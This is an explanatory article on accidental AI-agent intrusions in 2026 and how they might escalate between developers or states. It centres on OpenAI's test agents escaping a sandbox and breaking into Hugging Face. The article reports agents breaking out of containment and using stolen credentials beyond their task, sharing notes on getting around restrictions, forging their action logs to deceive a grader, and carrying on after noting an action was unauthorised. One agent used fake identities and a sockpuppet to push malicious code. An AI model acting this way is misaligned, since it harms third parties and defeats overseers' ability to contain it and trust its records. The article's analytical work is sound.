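# Accidental hostile acts between AI developers and the risk of escalation

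## What an unintended intrusion is and how it could escalate

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, without being told to. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

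An unintended intrusion is unauthorised access to another party's systems by an agent whose developer or operator did not intend it. The developer is the company or state body that builds and tests the AI model, and the operator is whoever sets the agent its task. At the time, the owner of the servers sees an intruder stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine, but does not know what anyone intended. People who believe they are under attack sometimes retaliate, so an accident in one company's test might grow into a conflict between companies or states.

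### Agents and hacking tests

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking many actions with software tools, with little or no human direction at each step. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) describes agents more briefly as systems that work on their own to handle tasks for humans. A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent runs a command, reads the result and runs another, sometimes thousands of times. The test environment at OpenAI gave agents a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install software, which are roughly the tools that a human programmer or hacker uses.

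A cyber capability evaluation tests how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model to learn how people could misuse it and which safeguards it needs. The model works in a sandbox, a computing environment that the developer has tried to seal off from the internet and from its own internal network.

OpenAI switched off some safeguards during the test to measure the most its models could do. These safeguards were classifiers, separate programs that come with a commercial model to detect and block high-risk hacking. With the classifiers running, a low score could mean either that the model cannot hack or only that a classifier stopped it. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, called switching them off "totally normal" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* and said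 the field had worked this way for years.

This arrangement relies heavily on the sandbox to contain a model that has been told to hack and lacks its usual restraints. The sandbox also has to let software in, because many tasks require the agent to install it. OpenAI let its agents fetch packages from an internal server, which was supposed to keep them from connecting directly to the internet. OpenAI said its controls balanced security and utility, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Saxe thought the company should probably have found a way to cut the test environment off from the outside world entirely.

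Unintended intrusions can also happen outside hacking tests. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, an OpenAI agent researching public medicine spending reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks on 18 June 2026 and entered non-public areas of Australia's Medicare statistics service. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber agency, described a much smaller case in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, both without the user's approval. By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed autonomous hacks, according to ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026).

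*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking out from breaking in. It treats both as having already happened, unlike full escape and the infiltration of an organisation by an AI insider, which remain hypothetical. An agent being tested in a sandbox must break out before it can break in anywhere else, but an agent that already has internet access for its work can skip the first step.

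It is debatable how well "unintended" describes such behaviour. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the July agent had not gone rogue but had cheated at its task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, answered that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. They disagreed mostly about the word "rogue", and neither suggested that anyone at OpenAI had picked Hugging Face as a target. Still, the agents' actions had a purpose of a sort, which a stray missile's path usually does not. They looked for a place where answers to their test might be, found passwords that worked there, and kept going. A victim reading the logs would see a competent operation, even though no person had ordered it.

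### What the victim may be facing

A network intrusion discovered in 2026 may be a deliberate attack by people, with or without AI. It may also come from an agent that someone misused. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) lists the case of GTG-1002, a Chinese-linked state group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. The third possibility is that the intrusion was unintended.

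The right response depends on the cause of the intrusion. If someone ordered an attack, a state wants to deter or punish them. If an operator misused the agent, the right response is to act against the operator and probably to ask the developer to close the account. If the intrusion was an accident, the victim mainly needs the developer to stop the agent, hand over its records and pay for the repairs.

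The three can leave much the same traces. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) distinguishes harm that is the purpose of a deployment from harm that is an unexpected consequence of a legitimate task, and points out that the owner of a system under attack has only a record of the requests. That record may not show who deployed the agent or why. Investigators are also used to looking for human culprits. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) uses a standard list of threat actors, which consists of states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, thrill seekers and insiders. The list covers some accidents, since a thrill seeker may do damage while probing and a well-meaning employee may make a bad mistake. But every entry is a person or a group of people, so an investigator working from the list would not find a machine acting without its owner's knowledge.

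When a victim is deciding whether to retaliate, the intent of the machine's human owner is what matters, because a threat, a lawsuit or a telephone call can reach only the owner. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that public debate has drifted away from the owner's intent and towards the machine's.

### How conflicts grow

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because thresholds depend on what each participant considers significant, the two sides may not share them. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one target purely because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation. Often a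 government does not know its own threshold until someone crosses it, and most governments very likely do not yet know theirs for foreign AI agents in their networks.

Morgan and colleagues describe three mechanisms of escalation. In deliberate escalation, the familiar kind, a party knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain by doing so, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. The gain may come from the act itself or from the warning it sends.

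In inadvertent escalation, one side acts on purpose but crosses a line that it did not know the other side had drawn. When UN forces drove into North Korea in 1950, Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had signalled its intentions too subtly and did not realise that the signal had failed. The classic study, Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), examines how ordinary conventional operations can create pressure to use nuclear weapons even though neither side prefers to. For instance, NATO attacks on Soviet radars and missile submarines might have made Moscow fear that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. Modern War Institute's *Escalation to nuclear war in the digital age* lists the causes that Posen identified: the security dilemma (one state's steps to protect itself look threatening to another), the fog of war, and military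 doctrines that favour the offensive. Johnson has since asked how AI-augmented weapons would affect this risk between nuclear-armed states. Unlike the use of those weapons, which is deliberate, an unintended intrusion begins with an act that no one chose.

That makes it a trigger for accidental escalation, in which a conflict grows because of an event nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Morgan and colleagues also call escalation accidental when troops act on purpose but against their leaders' wishes, because they misunderstood or ignored their orders. The agent is more like these troops than like the lost bombers.

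Herbert Lin (2012), in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace*, adds catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes two others into conflict. Party C attacks party A and makes the attack appear to come from B. A then retaliates against B, which believes that A has attacked it without cause. Lin thinks that the anonymity of computer networks may make such a false flag (evidence planted to make an intrusion look like someone else's work) easier to arrange than in physical warfare. AI agents that do enter other people's systems by accident might make a false flag easier to believe.

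The mechanisms can combine, and in the case of an unintended intrusion they probably would. The victim may take the accident for an attack and deliberately answer with a cyber operation of about the same size. The victim doesn't believe it has escalated, since the other side crossed the line first. The other side knows that it ordered no attack, so it sees the reply as the first one. A deliberate and even moderate response thus escalates the conflict inadvertently, and each party can sincerely say that the other began it. Morgan and colleagues remark that acting on a false report of an attack resembles accidental escalation. They give the example of August 1964, when the United States bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities after two of its destroyers had spent hours fighting off an attack that never took place. In an unintended intrusion, the break-in is real, but the victim is wrong about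 whether the other side intended it.

This mixture matters for prevention because threats can discourage deliberate escalation but do little about an event that nobody chose. Morgan and colleagues recommend reliable design, clear rules and good training to prevent accidents, and making thresholds known to prevent inadvertent escalation. For developers, the first would mean better sandboxes, and the second would mean some way of telling a victim quickly what has happened.

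### From intrusion to conflict in five steps

It helps to take the sequence apart and ask what has to go wrong at each point.

1. Intrusion. The agent goes beyond its task and enters someone else's system. Containment has to fail, and the agent has to reach something that its owner cares about enough to fight over. A gym's waiting list will not do.
2. Detection. An intrusion that nobody notices provokes nobody. The trouble starts when the victim finds the intruder before the developer knows that its agent is missing, because then there is no one to explain. In July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on the 16th; OpenAI detected suspicious activity on the 19th and told Hugging Face the next day.
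3. Attribution. The victim works out which machine, which organisation and which state, if any, is responsible. It may blame the wrong party altogether, or find the right company and wrongly assume that a government stands behind it.
4. Judgement of intent. The victim decides whether anyone meant to do it. The error that leads to conflict is to conclude that someone did.
5. Response. The victim acts on its conclusions. For conflict to follow, the reply has to cross a line that matters to the other side, which then replies in its turn.

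A victim that correctly traces an agent to a foreign developer can still wrongly believe that the developer, or its government, sent the agent on purpose. Lin lists conditions that make attribution harder, including techniques that investigators have not seen before, an unknown motive and the need to respond fast. An unintended intrusion may well meet all three. Few analysts would guess, for example, that an intruder's motive for breaking into a company was to look up the answers to an exam.

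Intent is also hard to read for a technical reason. Lin distinguishes cyber attack, which damages or disrupts a system, from cyber exploitation, which quietly takes information from it. Both use the same ways in and the same weaknesses. They differ only in the payload, the part of the operation that acts once inside, and an intruder can sometimes replace the payload remotely. A program that is copying files could later be changed to delete them, so a cautious defender may treat any intruder as a potential saboteur.

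For the last step, imposing costs, Lin mentions options ranging from economic sanctions and breaking diplomatic relations to a counter-operation in kind and even missile strikes. He warns that the target may regard such costs as an offensive act, especially when it is unclear who is doing what.

There is good reason not to be too alarmed by this chain. *Wars are not accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. The chain is compatible with that, because although an agent can cause the incident, at the fifth step somebody normally has to decide to retaliate, and they may ask questions first.

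### Who is on each side

The same intrusion carries very different risks depending on the parties. Two developers in the same country, such as OpenAI and Hugging Face in the United States, share courts, police and a government that can summon both, so a dispute between them is likely to end in a lawsuit or a settlement. The victim would blame a foreign state only if it badly misidentified the source of the intrusion.

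Developers in rival countries lack that safety net. If a Chinese laboratory found an American company's agent among its unreleased models, there would be no court that both sides trusted, and each government might regard its own developers as a national asset. A government could also easily blame the rival state for what a company did. Lohn notes that criminal hackers sometimes take direction from the country that shelters them, which blurs the line between the two, and a suspicious government could assume the same of a leading AI company. Lin describes how such suspicion reinforces itself. Hard evidence is scarce, so nation Blue relies on its general view of nation Red, and then finds plenty that seems to confirm Red's guilt. If Red is technically advanced, even a lack of traces looks like proof of its skill.

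When the victim is a foreign state, the party judging the intrusion has diplomats, intelligence services and armed forces. In the Medicare case, the agent reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how slowly the company had disclosed it (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). That response was mild, and Australia is a close ally of the United States. A government that already suspected Washington of spying on it might not be so restrained. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

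States also run their own agents. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported in August that agents in a British safety evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online. If an agent from a government's own test broke into a foreign ministry, the ministry would be right to trace the intrusion to that government, and whether it retaliated would depend only on whether it thought the intrusion was deliberate.

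## The OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026

The test behind the July intrusion was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that first appeared in a paper of 11 May 2026, as Willison notes. In each task, a model attacks a piece of software with a known weakness and must retrieve a "flag", a string of data meant to prove that it got in. Some of the tasks may be impossible. Before the incident, 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

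Hundreds of agents took part in the intrusion, though many accounts described only one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry for which OpenAI let investigators into its offices, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product with some of its safeguards turned off. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. OpenAI intended each agent to work without contact with the others.

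### Warning signs from May to early July

That separation had been failing since May. Agents in training runs discovered they could leave notes for one another on the internal server that supplied their software packages, and by 26 May some had used the same server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents then overloaded the server, and it failed on 4 July. The next day responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' passwords and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

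OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance, although colleagues had watched an agent use it weeks before. The leaders therefore closed the holes they had found and carried on. Fortune (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that one agent in earlier testing had left notes telling future versions of itself how to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

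The agents had also visited Hugging Face before July. On 13 May one of them used a stranger's exposed access token to search the site for a missing file, and on 26 May others used several such tokens to create a repository and set up a relay there. OpenAI has no evidence linking these visits to the July break-in. Reuters reported in September that researchers who had reviewed the May activity said the agents had hijacked user accounts and probed the site itself for vulnerabilities (CNA, *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, 2026).

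A developer that tells a victim a hostile act was accidental is more believable if it can also say it had no reason to expect such an act, and by July OpenAI could not quite say that.

### The intrusion, 8 to 13 July

Once online, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might host material connected with their test. On 9 July they took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on the open internet, and used it as an outside base. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer had left the program open to anyone and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials (access tokens) belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. On 11 July the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service. In under 13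 hours they went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruders' actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last on the afternoon of 13 July. It could do this because it had retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the outside base while fighting the intrusion. Schneier (2026) quotes the reconstruction at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production workers (servers that process datasets), gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code and internal messaging.

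The damage was small relative to the access the agents had gained. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models that users download from it. But an intruder with that much access could have done much more, and for several days Hugging Face could not tell whether this one would.

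### What each company knew

Until 20 July each company was looking into an incident of its own, and neither knew that it was the same one.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Finds an AI-driven intruder in its systems and shuts it out | Does not know that its agents are inside Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion; has told law enforcement; cannot name the model | Has not connected the break-in with its own tests |
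| 17 July | Gets an enquiry from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asks whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Still cannot say who was responsible | Receives an alert at 12:03 UTC about odd activity on its own network; starts stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, calls Hugging Face and learns of the match |
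| 21 July | Says publicly that it sees no malicious intent | Discloses that its models were responsible |

The right-hand column is based largely on OpenAI's own account. Journalists had reported much the same thing a month before the technical report. According to Security Affairs' *Reuters*, Reuters' sources said that OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew of it. Stimson (2026) reported the same delay in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

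Accounts differ on when the companies first discussed the breach and when Hugging Face detected it. Reuters reported that they first discussed it on or around 20 July, which fits OpenAI's account only if a customer's enquiry on 17 July doesn't count as discussing it. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests it detected the attack on Saturday 11 July. But in its notice of Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It also promised that alerts would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend may have delayed its response.

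### What Hugging Face believed before it knew

Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July shows what a capable victim could work out unaided. The company correctly identified the intruder as an autonomous system of agents, apparently built on a tool for security research, that had carried out the whole operation. It did not know which model the agents ran on, but considered two possibilities, a jailbroken hosted model (a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules) or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

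In both possibilities, someone deliberately chose a model to use as a weapon. Neither covers a developer's own test carrying out the attack without the developer's knowledge. Hugging Face wrote that the event matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. It also said its analysis separated real damage from "decoy activity", which implies that the intruder planned to mislead. On the evidence Hugging Face had, a hostile operator was by far the most likely explanation, and reporting the break-in to law enforcement was the obvious thing to do.

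One clue pointed the other way. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Journal that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and had not looked for anything a human attacker could sell. This suggests that the intruder was not an ordinary criminal, but it doesn't rule out a spy, who might want those datasets.

### Why commercial models would not read the logs

Hugging Face first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs consisted largely of real attack commands. Hugging Face said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, which helped them do in hours what would usually take days. They ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs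 inside the company.

The agents, meanwhile, had been working with their filters off. Willison regards the episode as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting the people who defend software. Hugging Face was more guarded, saying that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models and advising other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before they need one. That advice suits a company with spare hardware and staff who know how to use it. A hospital or a small ministry has neither, and would have taken longer to work out what had happened. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work.

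The alert that started OpenAI's investigation came from its own network, so The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* probably goes too far in doubting whether OpenAI would have identified the attack at all if Hugging Face had not turned to an open-weight model. But Hugging Face could confirm the link immediately only because it already knew which credentials the intruder had taken.

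### How the two companies found the link

As far as OpenAI could tell, the alert of 19 July was unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had been attacking its internal systems since the 13th and eventually read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for its monitoring tool. Responders began shutting the tests down on the evening of the 19th. They also examined an account the agents had been using to store files at another online service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.

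On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company to have them replaced. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. It added that its own investigation had found the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. Each of these links could have been a coincidence, but together they left little doubt, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably responsible.

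OpenAI found out what its own agents had done when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair.

### If the companies had not been in contact

The link could easily have taken much longer to find. According to OpenAI, the alert was triggered by the agents' activity on its own network, which was not part of the chain that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out, there would have been no alert on 19 July and perhaps no search of the files. OpenAI had read about the break-in by 17 July and had asked only whether its own data was safe.

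Hugging Face had the hostname, but could not have been sure from that alone that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI might have been another victim, as in a sense it was, or someone might have routed an attack through its machines or planted its name in the logs. Hugging Face would presumably have asked OpenAI eventually, and the FBI could have demanded records from Modal and from Organization 1. Silence between two American companies would therefore most likely lead to a delay of some weeks and an awkward criminal investigation.

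The outlook is worse if one of the developers is foreign. Schneier, a well-known writer on security, asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and concludes that "This would be an international crisis." He gives no argument for this, and the modest damage is evidence against it. Still, much of what kept the July incident calm would have been missing. A Chinese developer might not have been a customer with a reason to call. If it had found an American company's passwords among its agents' files, it could have deleted them and hoped not to be found out, knowing that the FBI already had a report. An American victim that traced the intrusion to China by itself could easily have mistaken it for a deliberate attack.

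### What the agents were after

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had broken into Hugging Face to take the solutions. Hugging Face came to the same view in its reconstruction, and "answers to a test" has been the usual summary since.

METR's investigators found that within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They had gathered from a paper about ExploitGym that the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they expected to fail that check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and the operation did not improve their scores.

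METR's account is probably more accurate, because its investigators had the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI accepted much of this account in its August summary. The difference hardly matters to Hugging Face, since on either account the agents were cheating on a test and had no grievance against the company. It matters more to anyone who hopes to infer an agent's purpose from its behaviour, because two competent companies with access to the logs agreed on a motive that was close but not quite right.

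What the agents wrote also bears on Woodward and Hobbhahn's argument about the word "rogue", though neither had seen it when they spoke to Scientific American. One agent noted that they were attacking a third party with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope", and that this was arguably unauthorised, then reminded itself of the goal. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A third then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

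This supports Hobbhahn's use of "rogue", by which he meant behaviour that veers far from what the developer intended, not malicious aims of the machine's own. An agent that notes it is probably breaking the rules and carries on is doing more than following instructions too literally. Woodward's word, cheating, also fits, since people who cheat in exams generally know that it isn't allowed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved with some caution. Woodward and Hobbhahn both put part of the blame on OpenAI. Woodward called letting the agent get so far "probably slightly reckless", and Hobbhahn said that whoever builds the AI has to be able to contain it.

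### How OpenAI's account changed, and who checked it

OpenAI went public quickly, the day after it found the link, but its account needed several corrections. Its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026), mentioned a "pre-release model". An update a week later said this was an internal prototype never meant for release, and added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. The Record pointed out on 21 July that OpenAI and Hugging Face described materially different routes into the systems. Later reports showed that each company had described the part it could see. A talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August gave more details, and the full technical report followed on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI found the link.

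The corrections look like the normal result of a company describing an event it is still investigating, rather than a sign of bad faith. But a government deciding how to respond to an intrusion would already have the first version, and might well take the corrections as evidence that it was a cover story.

Independent checking has been limited. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. Because there was so much material, the investigators had to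 leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

The inquiry focused on 7–13 July and on how the agents behaved. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, the earlier training incidents or the later attacks on OpenAI's network. Nobody independent has therefore published an examination of what OpenAI's staff knew and when, which a suspicious victim would most want checked. CrowdStrike, a security company, validated key findings, but it was working for OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has also not published the prompt containing the agents' instructions. Those instructions would be the most direct evidence that nobody told the agents to attack anyone.

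METR also found that the agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions so that the grader would not catch them. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small, successful forgeries. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors finally see, and that the agents were trying to deceive the automatic grader and rarely people. Even so, the finding could make it harder for a developer to clear itself by handing over its agents' records.

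### How Hugging Face and the authorities responded

Hugging Face chose not to treat OpenAI as an enemy. On the day of the disclosure, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" and thanked OpenAI for working with his company. He also argued that AI safety needs openness and that no single company working in secret will solve it. The two companies then investigated together, and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack. The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

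Hugging Face had good reasons to be generous. It had already contained the intrusion, its losses were small, and OpenAI was a customer that had come forward voluntarily. It is hard to know how much of the goodwill would have survived if any one of these had not been true.

State authorities were less forgiving. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August (Gold, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Alabama is investigating whether the company's safety controls and oversight broke state consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Other attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). California opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena on 1 October (Duball, *OpenAI faces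 California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware's justice department, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier, also subpoenaed OpenAI (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2 November 2026).

These are demands for information and may lead to no further action. Schneier had asked in early August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from a laboratory. The worm's author was convicted under that law.

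Two US representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident as an example of their concerns. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to throttle or shut down their most powerful models. It would also require developers to report certain serious events, including a loss of control, but only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The July intrusion began inside a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under the bill.

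## Other unintended intrusions by AI agents in 2026

Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July and found three intrusions within another day. By mid-October, OpenAI, Meta, Google and a British government institute had all acknowledged that agents had acted on systems they were not meant to access. Most of these agents were taking hacking tests, as in July. Others, mainly OpenAI's, were looking things up on the web, and one of those broke into a government's system.

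### Hacking tests with a live connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The three intrusions came from six of those runs. In each run, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym. Anthropic had told the model that everything around it was simulated and that it had no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments.

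In one exercise, the fictional company that the agent was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious damage of the three cases. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on, and in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

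In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, because the fictional company's setup instructions named a package that did not exist. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the agent used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It later dismissed this concern, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged.

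The third agent, an internal research model, could not reach its intended target and scanned about 9,000 others before breaking into one company's web application. It later worked out that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July, three days after finding the last of the cases, and published its account on 30 July. The earliest intrusions dated from April, so at least one victim had gone about three months without knowing. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

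Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also got onto the open internet during tests that Irregular was running. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects these cases on his blog, quotes the companies' statements and the press reports. OpenAI said in early August that a fictional target's name had matched a real domain, and that its model mistook the real website for part of the simulation and exploited it. This resembles Anthropic's first case so closely that the two companies' models may well have been attempting the same exercise. After the news site The Information reported Meta's case, Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security hole at another company. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

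Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it had found in a public repository in the other two. Each time, it stopped once it determined that the company was real. Google knew about all three intrusions in July but said nothing in public until September, when The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the matter did not warrant public disclosure because the model had harmed nobody and had stopped as soon as it realised its mistake.

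That is defensible as a judgement of the damage. But Google passed up three easy chances to start a record of reporting its small accidents. A developer would badly want such a record if it had to persuade a stranger that a large intrusion was an accident too.

### The British government's test

Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests companies' models, ran its own hacking tests from 25 to 28 July, a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. It had switched off the developers' classifiers and deliberately given the agents internet access. According to its technical paper, as quoted by Willison, the agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts at two challenges. Most of these cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a few involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

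In the worst incident, Mythos 5 mistook a stranger's open-source project for part of the challenge and tried to get malicious code into it. The agent opened an account on GitHub, where programmers share code, and submitted its change. It emailed the project's maintainers under invented names and used a second account to vouch for the first. When an outsider warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, then timed a supporting comment from the second account to make it look independent. The episode lasted about a day and a half. The attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, nobody was harmed. The institute published its paper about a week after the tests ended.

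This is the only case so far in which a state operated the agent. A maintainer who traced the emails would have found that they came from the British government, and would have had the false names and fake witness as evidence.

### Research agents on government websites

The break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics service began with a request to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It failed, then tried the Medicare portal and succeeded.

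According to OpenAI's later email, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, deleted anything or set up lasting access. The test file did no damage, but it showed that the agent could write to a government server as well as read from it.

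Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, first heard of the break-in from OpenAI. The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email nearly 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox and had confirmed the flaw by 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the matter nine days after the email arrived. Albanese made it public on 23 September, 96 days after the break-in.

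The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also concluded that the government's own procedures work well for malicious activity but were not designed to identify an incident like this one. Staff correctly treated OpenAI's email as a report of a server vulnerability, so for several days nobody considered what else it might mean that a foreign company's AI agent had found the vulnerability by exploiting it.

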